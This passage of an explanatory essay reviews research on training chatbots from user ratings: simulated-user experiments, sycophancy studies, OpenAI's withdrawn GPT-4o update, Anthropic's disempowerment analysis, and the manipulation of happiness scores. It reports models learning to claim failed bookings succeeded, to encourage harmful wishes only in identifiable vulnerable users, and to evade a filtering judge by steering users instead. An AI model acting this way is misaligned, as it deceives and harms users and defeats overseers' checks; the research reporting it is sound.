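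Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice test. These estimates suggest that the model's claims had come to follow its beliefs less closely, although its beliefs about the products had become no less accurate. Another language model classified the claims, so the percentages depend partly on its judgments, but the change is too large for a few misclassified replies to explain.

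### Learning from simulated thumbs

In all these experiments, the rater judged whether something was true or had worked. A user's thumbs-up can also express relief, or gratitude for permission to do what she already wanted to do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a model learns from such ratings. They use "feedback gaming" as the general term for getting good ratings by exploiting the rater's weaknesses.

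They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeated one cycle:

1. The model talks with simulated users, each with a written background and a problem.
2. A second language model plays the user and gives the conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
3. A training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, makes the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely.
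4. The updated model begins a new round with new conversations.

The researchers continued training until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version, the one a company would probably release. The conversations covered four kinds of task.

| Task | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
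| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | To claim that the booking had worked, carry on as if nothing had failed, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as trying a cigarette | A pleasant experience soon after taking the step | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took it |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

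The false booking is deceptive inflation because the user can't see that the tool failed. In the therapy task, by contrast, the user may know that the habit is harmful, and the model gets a thumbs-up by supporting it against her better judgement. In the advice task, the model changes what the user does, and her experience afterwards makes her rate the model more generously.

The harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, although the method was not designed to find them. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

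Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated therapy users sensible enough to punish bad advice. The rest rewarded it, and had backgrounds that suggested gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when these vulnerable users were just 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to give them bad advice and everyone else proper advice. It could do this even if the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible, as long as something in their backgrounds set them apart. No other policy would have earned as high a rating, because this one gave each group the advice it rewarded.

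Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying to the user. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so it is weak evidence of intent. But the result suggests that developers can't rely on written reasoning to prevent harmful behaviour that training has rewarded.

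### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training on user feedback, but the harmful advice in the therapy task hardly declined, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. The examples cover general cases, and the model could learn to respond safely in those while still giving the vulnerable users harmful advice.

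The other remedy was to filter the training data with a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which removed conversations it judged harmful. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked best on every task.

In the booking task, the filter changed the kind of harm. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, because the judge could detect that lie. Instead, it learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, and the judge often let this through. The filter had become part of the measure because it decided which well-rated conversations counted, so training favoured whatever both the user and the judge would accept.

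In the therapy and political tasks, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and the researchers discarded a large share of the data. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained, so missed cases don't fully explain the result. It apparently learned a general tendency from examples that each looked acceptable.

Standard tests would not have revealed the harm. On public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ, so tests for harm to small groups need a different design. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the behaviour in the therapy task about as harmful as before, so a company that checked only the benchmarks could have concluded that the safety data had worked.

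### Are simulated users good evidence?

Williams and colleagues told one language model how to play users who reward bad behaviour, then trained a second model to please them. A natural objection is that the result was built into the setup, and the researchers partly accept this. They call the advice task unrealistic because its users reliably enjoy the harmful step and then rate the assistant higher for it. They also call it unrealistic to assume that every therapy user is exploitable.

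The researchers' main reply is that the users need not be typical. If a small minority would reward harmful behaviour and the model can tell who they are, training can teach it to target them. People have plenty of reasons to give such ratings: they like to hear that they are right, they rate before the consequences arrive, and they don't see when a tool has failed. A trial on real people would have meant repeatedly exposing some of them to harmful advice, so the researchers had ethical as well as financial reasons not to run one.

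They also cited Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but this part of their reply is now weaker. Micah Carroll co-wrote both the paper on simulated users and the re-examination. He and his colleagues still hold that optimising for feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they distinguish between the ratings of paid annotators and those of users. A model may have a great deal of information about a user, but it usually has none about the annotator who will score its reply, so with annotators it can exploit only the weaknesses they tend to share.

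*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of training chat models in a live product, reports some evidence from real users' ratings. A model that predicted users' thumbs-up looked useful at first because it largely agreed with the developers' preference-based reward model, but the developers judged it unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave their thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor learned to score flattery highly. Users also tended to leave useful clarifying questions unrated and rate the final answer instead. The best-known case of this problem in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

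So real ratings have at least some of the weaknesses that the researchers assumed in the simulation. The simulation can't show how many people would reward the dangerous replies, or how strongly, because the researchers set both. It does show that the number of people can be very small.

### Where sycophancy comes from

A model might flatter users because people prefer flattery, or because training exaggerates a slight preference for it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) distinguish these two causes in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and sort the possible replies into those that agree with the user and those that correct her. In their idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities, where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of optimisation.

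Take a simple case in which every agreeing reply scores g points more than every correction. If the share of agreeing replies was p before training, afterwards it is

p·e^(βg) / (p·e^(βg) + 1 − p).

Suppose the model agrees with a mistake 20 per cent of the time, and raters prefer agreement in 73 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap g of one point. Training then raises the model's rate of agreement to 40 per cent with β = 1 and to 65 per cent with β = 2. If the model knows the subject well and initially agrees only 1 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 raises the rate to only 2.7 per cent. If raters prefer corrections, g is negative and the same training reduces sycophancy.

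In practice, scores vary among agreeing replies and among correcting ones. Weak optimisation increases agreement if agreeing replies have the higher average score. Correcting replies can have the higher average even if raters usually choose agreement, because raters may mildly prefer most agreeing replies but overwhelmingly reject a few. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can still increase agreement.

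Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a mistaken suggestion from the user, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. When the researchers selected the best-scoring of many replies, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. The pressure that produces sycophancy in RLHF therefore does not always favour agreement, and on most of these prompts it favoured correcting the user.

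They suspect, but have not tested, that the effect is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because she will still tend to believe any mistake she made in the prompt. If they are right, Joan's thumbs-up on a reply about the budget she drafted is a poorer training signal than a stranger's.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined human preference judgements directly. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies and subtracted how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five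 countries.

Much of this preference was reasonable, because people liked agreement with true claims. But the datasets differed on invalid moral or interpersonal claims, where raters favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Who the raters are and what the developer asks them to judge seem to matter a good deal.

This weakens the common explanation that people simply reward flattery, but it doesn't rule out the data as a cause. A reward model that sees many cases where agreement was right may learn to favor agreement in general, even with false claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train models on the three datasets to test it.

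A training experiment tested a different source of sycophancy, the written instructions that developers give to AI judges. The researchers picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and asked a language model to write a scoring guide for each. The social harmony guide included an instruction to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on such guides wrongly agreed with users in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent when the guides favoured the opposite values. Guides for randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant instruction can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens.

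Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their largest effect without any further training. They gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's question, as an assistant with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so extra text alone did not cause the rise. The users were synthetic and their questions were written to invite agreement, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile rather than how often real users receive inappropriate agreement.

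Memory also gives a model the kind of information that the model in the therapy task used to identify vulnerable users. Even without a profile, the 14 models wrongly agreed with the user in 34 per cent of cases when she signalled in her question that she did not want to be contradicted, and in 14 per cent when she seemed open to it.

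## What deployed chatbots show about approval ratings

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Four days later, the company began to withdraw the update. The model had started to flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Experiments with simulated users had suggested the year before that training on such ratings could cause this behaviour. OpenAI described what happened with real users in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

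### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows the company's written principles for its models (the Model Spec) and whether users like it. The weight of each signal shapes the resulting model. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

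Some invented figures show how changes that each look harmless can add up to this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If feedback has a share w of the total weight, the flattering reply leads by

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

points, so it wins once w passes one third. Now suppose three changes each move 12 per cent of the weight towards what users like. Any one of them, or any two, leaves the frank reply ahead. All three bring w to 36 per cent, and training begins to favour flattery.

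Before a launch, OpenAI tested the new model on sets of questions, had expert staff spend time talking to it, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic. Results on the test questions were generally good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and sycophancy did not come up explicitly. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require a sycophancy test before release.

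The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the unease of a few staff, a decision it has since called wrong. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up ratings, so a good result was likely whether or not the model had become more useful.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

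OpenAI then announced that it would add sycophancy tests to its pre-launch checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test results were good. This last change matters most for Goodhart's law because it allows a judgement from outside the measure to overrule it. The earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That might catch advice that people come to regret within a month, but it would miss advice that has changed what they are satisfied with.

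OpenAI's explanation is plausible, and the company could see its own training data, but it offered the explanation as an early assessment. Several changes went out together, and neither post reports a version trained without the thumbs signal, the obvious way to isolate its effect. OpenAI also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. In OpenAI's account, agreeable replies scored well and training made them more common, which could happen without the model intending to influence anyone.

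### Which conversations Claude's users liked

OpenAI noticed its mistake because the change was sudden and obvious. A steadier tendency to reward harmful conversations would be harder to see. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for one in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025.

The researchers wanted to know how often a conversation might disempower somebody. They defined a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it leads a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have such a result, and kept it separate from cases where the result seemed to have occurred.

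A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations in which the issue hardly arose, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest from none to severe on each of three patterns. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| Potential for | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
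| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the chatbot | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

More than 95 per cent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a grader that called every severe case moderate would also meet it. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The contrast between topics is probably more reliable. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of conversations about software.

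When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it mostly did so by agreeing with what the person already thought, and rarely by making things up. Some users suspected that relatives or government agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary coincidences as confirmation. Others asked Claude to judge their partner or to give them the exact words to send. People usually sought this help and seldom resisted it. The pattern is more consistent with a system that goes along with its users than with one that tries to steer them, though transcripts can't establish what a model intends.

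To find out how people felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three patterns, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Where the harm seemed to have happened, the share fell well below average if the user had acted against their own values or voiced a distorted value judgement, but stayed above average if they had taken up a false belief.

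One would expect this contrast if people rate what they believe happened. Someone who thinks the neighbours are spying on her, and thanks Claude for opening her eyes, has no reason to press thumbs-down. But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised distorted actions and value judgements by expressions of regret such as "it wasn't me", and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to give a good rating. For false beliefs, the signs included the person acting on the belief, which requires no regret.

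Many regrets will also never show up in the ratings. If Joan's assistant drafts a furious message to her sister, Joan may press thumbs-up because the wording is exactly what she wanted. She may regret the message the next morning, but the company will learn this only if she returns to the same conversation and says so.

The high ratings don't prove that people prefer the harmful part of these conversations. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody rated what Claude might have said instead. Users who came for reassurance might have rated a more careful reply just as highly. The same pattern appeared within every subject area, so differences between subjects, such as relationship advice and programming, can't explain it. But users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they tend to rate the ones that were especially good or bad.

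Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies would favour disempowering ones. They had a model write 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to choose the best. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen changed little as the reward model chose from more replies. It therefore didn't clearly favour disempowering replies, as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't filter them out either. The grader that classified the replies was noisy, which may have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

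### The same conflict with a flattering or a critical chatbot

The ratings from Claude include no comparison between different replies to similar people, which an experiment can provide. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side, then ran three such experiments.

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, four from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and seven open-weight models from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral. They tested whether a model approved of what the user had done or planned to do, whereas earlier tests mostly checked whether it would agree with a false statement. They used a language model to judge the replies and calculated the share of approving replies among those that clearly approved or disapproved.

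On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved in 39 per cent of cases. The abstract gives the models' rate as 49 per cent higher, which appears to mean percentage points, because the paper's chart plots the difference from the human baseline. If so, the models approved in about 88 per cent of cases. When the user described something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models approved in 47 per cent of cases.

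The remaining test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues selected posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them. The Decoder quotes one in which the writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". The gap between models and humans is partly due to the selection, which set the human rate at zero. Still, a model that agreed with the community would not have sided with the writer half the time.

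In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight turns. Cheng and colleagues had set the chatbot either to approve or to disapprove, and the approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, and the table gives the estimated effect of the approving version in points.

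| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, participants who used the approving version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the others and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more. In their messages to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approval.

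A warm, human-sounding tone made no significant difference to these judgements. Participants rated the reply lower when told it came from an AI rather than a person, but it still affected them. Many described the approving version as objective or fair. The approving replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain their effect, though this came from an exploratory analysis.

Each participant saw only one version, so "preference" here means that one group gave higher ratings than the other. There was also no neutral version, so the difference could come from approval making people surer of themselves, criticism making them doubt themselves, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but participants often took them for approval. In the live chat, no crowd had judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who ended up feeling they were in the right may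 have been correct. The experiments with imagined quarrels avoid this problem because the community had judged the behaviour, but they asked people about somebody else's life.

All the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers measured what people intended after one session, not whether they later apologised. Within those limits, this study provides the strongest causal evidence of the three because it assigned participants at random. The replies themselves changed both people's judgement and their ratings. The experiments don't establish that the change in judgement led to the better ratings, since people may simply have enjoyed the approval. This matters little for a company that trains on the ratings, because the reply that left people less willing to apologise would earn the higher reward either way.

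Cheng and colleagues suggest that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models in this direction. Their experiments don't test this, because the researchers decided which chatbot would approve. They also provide no evidence about whether any commercial model intends to influence its users.

### Whether newer models flatter less

GPT-4o and most of the other models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared, though it gives no rates with that statement. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties, but such a general finding can't show how often the model flatters people.

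Some independent evidence suggests improvement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave models a user profile, it made almost no difference to Claude 4.6 Opus and the most difference to the much older GPT-4o Mini. The two models also differ in size and maker, so age may not be the reason.

Researchers at the technical university of Würzburg-Schweinfurt in Germany wrote 192 questions in which someone describes their own manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks for approval. The chatbots objected in nine cases out of ten, according to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, an article on the study by the Bulgarian broadcaster БНТ Новини. In one question, the writer keeps telling their parents about a brother's financial risks and a sister's impulsive spending, and asks whether it isn't natural for the parents to come to trust the writer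 more. Alibaba's model Qwen called this healthy and mature, while Claude pointed out several warning signs. When the chatbots did agree, it was usually in morally grey cases such as white lies to a partner.

The approval rate of about one in ten and the 47 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found for harmful actions probably come from similar generations of models, since the Würzburg models were already at least a year old. The difference is therefore not evidence of a decline. The rate also depends on how replies are counted. Cheng and colleagues left out replies that took no clear side, and the median model had only 1,432 clear replies to 6,560 statements. If 47 per cent of those replies were approving, the model explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of all the statements, and a company could report either figure for the same behaviour.

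БНТ Новини reports that even Google's latest Gemini model missed the score that Google treats as the sign of a well-balanced system. The problem therefore remains, at least by Google's own test.

A single score may also combine things that change separately. Clubic's *« Tu as raison »* describes a study from October 2026 in which four researchers located distinct internal representations for flattery, for compliant agreement and for agreement with good reason. They could strengthen or weaken each without much effect on the other two. A developer might thus remove the gushing compliments that users complain about without changing the chatbot's readiness to agree. Conversely, ChatGPT softened its tone but kept its position in a journalist's informal test for TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert*. It held to the scientific consensus on climate change under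 pressure, but apologised for having been "too defensive" when the journalist made emotional appeals.

Newer models probably flatter less crudely than GPT-4o did in April 2025. How much less is uncertain, because these tests used different questions and judges, and a fair comparison would use the same ones for old and new models.

A less sycophantic model also won't necessarily have fewer harmful conversations. In the sample of rated Claude conversations, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. People may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have started to leave ratings. As models made fewer simple mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may also have become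 a smaller part of the sample. Anthropic can't say which explanation is right, but it concludes that reducing sycophancy won't be enough, because many of these users ask the chatbot to decide for them, and a model can do that without flattering them.

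## How reported happiness can rise while life does not improve

A company that no longer trusts thumbs-up ratings could instead ask its users how happy they are. Joan knows how her week felt, even though she can't check the figures in a budget. But the number she gives may not show how well her life is going, because it may not match her feelings, and her feelings may not be all that makes a life good. There are therefore three things to distinguish: her answer (the measure M), the feeling it reports, and her well-being (the intended value V).

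### From a feeling to a number

Joan's answer depends on more than how she feels. A response function sets out what goes into it:

M = ρ(f, c, m, p)

Here f is how she has felt during the week, c is the standard she compares it with, m is her mood when the question appears, and p is her wish to please whoever is asking. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the rule by which she turns all this into a number. Nobody knows the exact rule, but a version that simply adds the parts is enough for an illustration:

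M = 5 + (f − c) + m + p

This fits the earlier example, in which Joan's score rose from 5 to 8. Settling the rent raises f from 6 to 7, which adds one point. The assistant adds the other two by lowering c from 6 to 5 and raising m from 0 to 1, while p stays at zero.

An assistant rewarded for Joan's answer can influence every part of it. It can lower c by telling her about people who have been out of work for two years, and raise m by asking right after good news. It can raise p by mentioning how hard it has tried for her this week and then asking her for the score directly. A friend might tell Joan the same stories to comfort her, and might be right to. But the company would take the higher score as evidence that her life had improved.

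Ordinary surveys have similar weaknesses. *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?* (Frey and Stutzer, 2008) lists the order and wording of questions, the scale and the person's current mood among the influences on reported well-being. Random influences do little harm in a large survey because they cancel out in the average, as Frey and Gallus (2013) point out in *Subjective Well-Being and Policy*. An optimiser's influences all push the answers up, so they raise the average too.

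The standard c is the hardest part to determine. In March, Joan might have given an ordinary week without work a 5, and in June she gives the same sort of week a 7. She may have adapted, so that such a week feels better, which raises f. Or the week may feel the same and she has changed what she counts as a 7, which is a scale shift and lowers c. Both changes produce the same score.

Some well-known findings about happiness could reflect either real adaptation or a shift in how people use the rating scale. Frey and Stutzer cite research in which average life satisfaction fell when people acquired a moderate disability and had almost fully recovered two years later. They also cite estimates that two-thirds or more of the benefit of a higher income wears off after about a year. They treat both results as adaptation. Even if the adaptation is real, they think happiness scores can't settle some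 questions, such as whether a court should award less to an accident victim who adapts well. Preferences that people have adapted to deprivation raise a similar problem.

An average can also rise because different people answer. Take ten users whose scores in March average 6:

| Users | March | April | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six users | 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 6 | Nothing |
| One user | 5 | 6 | The app asks her after a pleasant chat |
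| One user | 4 | 5 | She now compares herself with people who are worse off |
| Two users | 3, 3 | – | The app no longer asks them |

In April the average is 7, but nobody's life feels any better. Three quarters of the rise comes from leaving out the two unhappiest users, who could become far more miserable without affecting the average. The company would discover this if it compared the same eight people in both months, because their average rose only from 6.75 to 7. It would still count that quarter of a point as an improvement.

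### Whether happiness scores can be compared

Economists disagree about how much average reported happiness means, even when nobody is trying to raise it. *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that for decades most economists identified utility with preferences and gave up on measuring feelings. Interest returned in the 1970s, and happiness research is now a large field. In *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2014) object to one of its most basic steps, which is claiming that one group is happier on average than another.

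Someone who ticks "pretty happy" reveals only that her happiness lies between two cut-off points. The answers rank people by happiness but don't measure how far apart they are. Suppose everyone in one town answers 6 out of 10, while in another town half the people answer 4 and half answer 9. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the second town looks happier. But perhaps the difference in happiness between a 4 and a 6 is larger than two points, so that a 6 should count as 7 while 4 and 9 stay the same. Then the first town is happier, by 7 to 6.5, though nobody's answer or rank has changed.

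Bond and Lang prove that, in standard statistical models, the ranking of two groups by average happiness can almost always be reversed. They assume that happiness has no upper or lower limit and follows the same type of distribution in both groups, though the centre and spread may differ. Unless the spreads are equal, neither group is ahead at every level of happiness, so some stretching of the scale will reverse the averages and fit the answers equally well.

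In one of their examples, the ranking of two groups reverses without any stretching of the scale. In group A, 20 per cent are very happy, 25 per cent pretty happy and 55 per cent not too happy. In group B, the figures are 15, 30 and 55. Group A has the higher average score whatever points a researcher gives the three answers, as long as happier answers get more points. But if happiness follows a normal curve in each group, and both groups use the same cut-offs, group A has the lower estimated average. Its extra "very happy" answers imply a wider spread, and a wider normal curve also places the group's unhappy members lower.

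Bond and Lang's *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) reports that plausible transformations of the happiness scale reverse standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research. It also reports that tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups use the same rule to turn feelings into answers.

Defenders of the scores reply that the scores predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used surveys that followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia for 20 to 34 years. They compared people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health in one year with whether they moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the next. In 9 of 12 comparisons, the satisfaction score alone predicted the action better than combined economic and social variables, such as income, education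 and marital status.

Some of these margins were tiny, and Kaiser and Oswald concede that nine out of twelve is not conclusive. They also found that in all three countries, the chance of leaving fell in an almost straight line as satisfaction rose. This pattern would be hard to explain if people picked their numbers arbitrarily.

So the answers carry information about feelings. It is less certain that the steps on the scale are equal, because a straight line implies equal steps only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with unhappiness. Bond and Lang had already considered tying happiness scores to some outcome, but objected that the conclusions might depend on which outcome the researcher chose, and that it might then be better to study the outcome directly.

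Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, have since estimated how much this matters in practice. They measure how uneven a scale is by dividing the spread of the gaps between neighbouring answers by the largest spread possible. A scale with equal steps scores 0, and one where a single step covers the whole difference in feeling scores 1. In the example of the two towns, moving the 6 to 7 and spacing the other answers evenly around it gives a score of about 0.1, a fairly slight distortion. In their experiments, people used scales in a mildly uneven way, and extreme cases were rare.

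They then reproduced 73 papers from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results changed sign under some plausible stretching of the scale. If the answers show only the order of happiness levels, as Bond and Lang maintain, the share rises to about 60 per cent. Precise estimates were much less likely to change sign than weak ones. Comparisons of the size of effects, such as how much income would make up for losing a job, were unreliable even under plausible assumptions. Bond and Lang are therefore right that reversals are common in principle, but many published findings about what raises or lowers happiness probably hold.

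Kaiser and Lepinteur set aside whether a 6 means the same to a person as it did a year ago. For Joan's company this is the more pressing question, because the assistant may have changed what she means by a 6. Kaiser and Oswald's results can't settle it either, because their data come from general surveys in which nobody was rewarding an assistant for higher answers.

### When a government has promised a higher score

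Bhutan declared Gross National Happiness a goal in the 1970s, and several larger countries have since announced similar aims. Frey and Stutzer think researchers can measure happiness usefully, but they oppose governments trying to maximise it. Politicians also care about their ideology and private interests, and they need votes, so a government that has promised a higher index has a reason to raise it by whatever means are easiest.

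Frey and Gallus describe how a government could manipulate reported happiness at each stage of a survey. Beforehand, it can try to influence how the media describe the state of the country. It can then arrange the questions favourably, leave out groups such as prisoners, and follow up on missing answers only in areas where it expects happy ones. Afterwards, it can discard low scores as insincere or announce that a different index is now official. Fraud would be harder to prove than with most economic figures because no outsider can observe a feeling.

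Citizens also gain a reason to misreport their happiness. Someone on the left who lives under a right-wing government may say she is less happy than she is, and a supporter of the government may say she is happier. Frey and Gallus note that respondents lose nothing by answering this way and that nobody can check their answers. But one answer among many thousands has almost no effect, so the temptation may be weak. Frey and Gallus offer no data on how often people misreport for this reason.

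Both papers document the manipulation of other statistics, but neither cites a government that has falsified a happiness index. Before the launch of the euro, countries that wanted to join had to keep their budget deficits within 3 per cent of national income, and several, most notably Greece and Italy, used accounting tricks to appear to do so. Governments have also lowered the official unemployment rate by no longer counting the long-term unemployed as part of the workforce. The papers argue by analogy from these cases, which is reasonable because the incentive is the same and a happiness figure is easier to alter.

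Joan's company has most of the same opportunities, because it writes the question, chooses when to ask it and keeps the records. Software that tests different wordings and times of day, and keeps whichever produce the highest scores, will find the flattering ones even if nobody decides to cheat.

Frey and Gallus would rather have governments publish many indicators, which are harder to manipulate all at once. Bond also prefers several measures to one, but in a Purdue University news release by Paul (2019) he calls a single summary score "a really seductive thing".

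### When the happiness is real

A higher score can also accurately reflect how someone feels. Suppose Joan reports a 9 because she feels wonderful, and the only doubt is whether her life is going well.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you wanted. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that we want to do certain things as well as experience doing them. He also argued that we want to be a certain kind of person, which a body in a tank can't be because it is neither brave nor kind, and that we want contact with a reality that people haven't made up. If he was right, something matters to us besides how our lives feel.

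Hedonists, who hold that well-being consists entirely in the balance of pleasure over pain, have several answers. One is that people may refuse for reasons unrelated to the value of reality, such as fear that the machine will break down, worry that their children will need them, or simple attachment to the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine that their present life was the simulation and to say whether they would unplug. When he told them nothing bad about the life outside, roughly half chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered as much as Nozick thought, far more of them should have wanted to leave.

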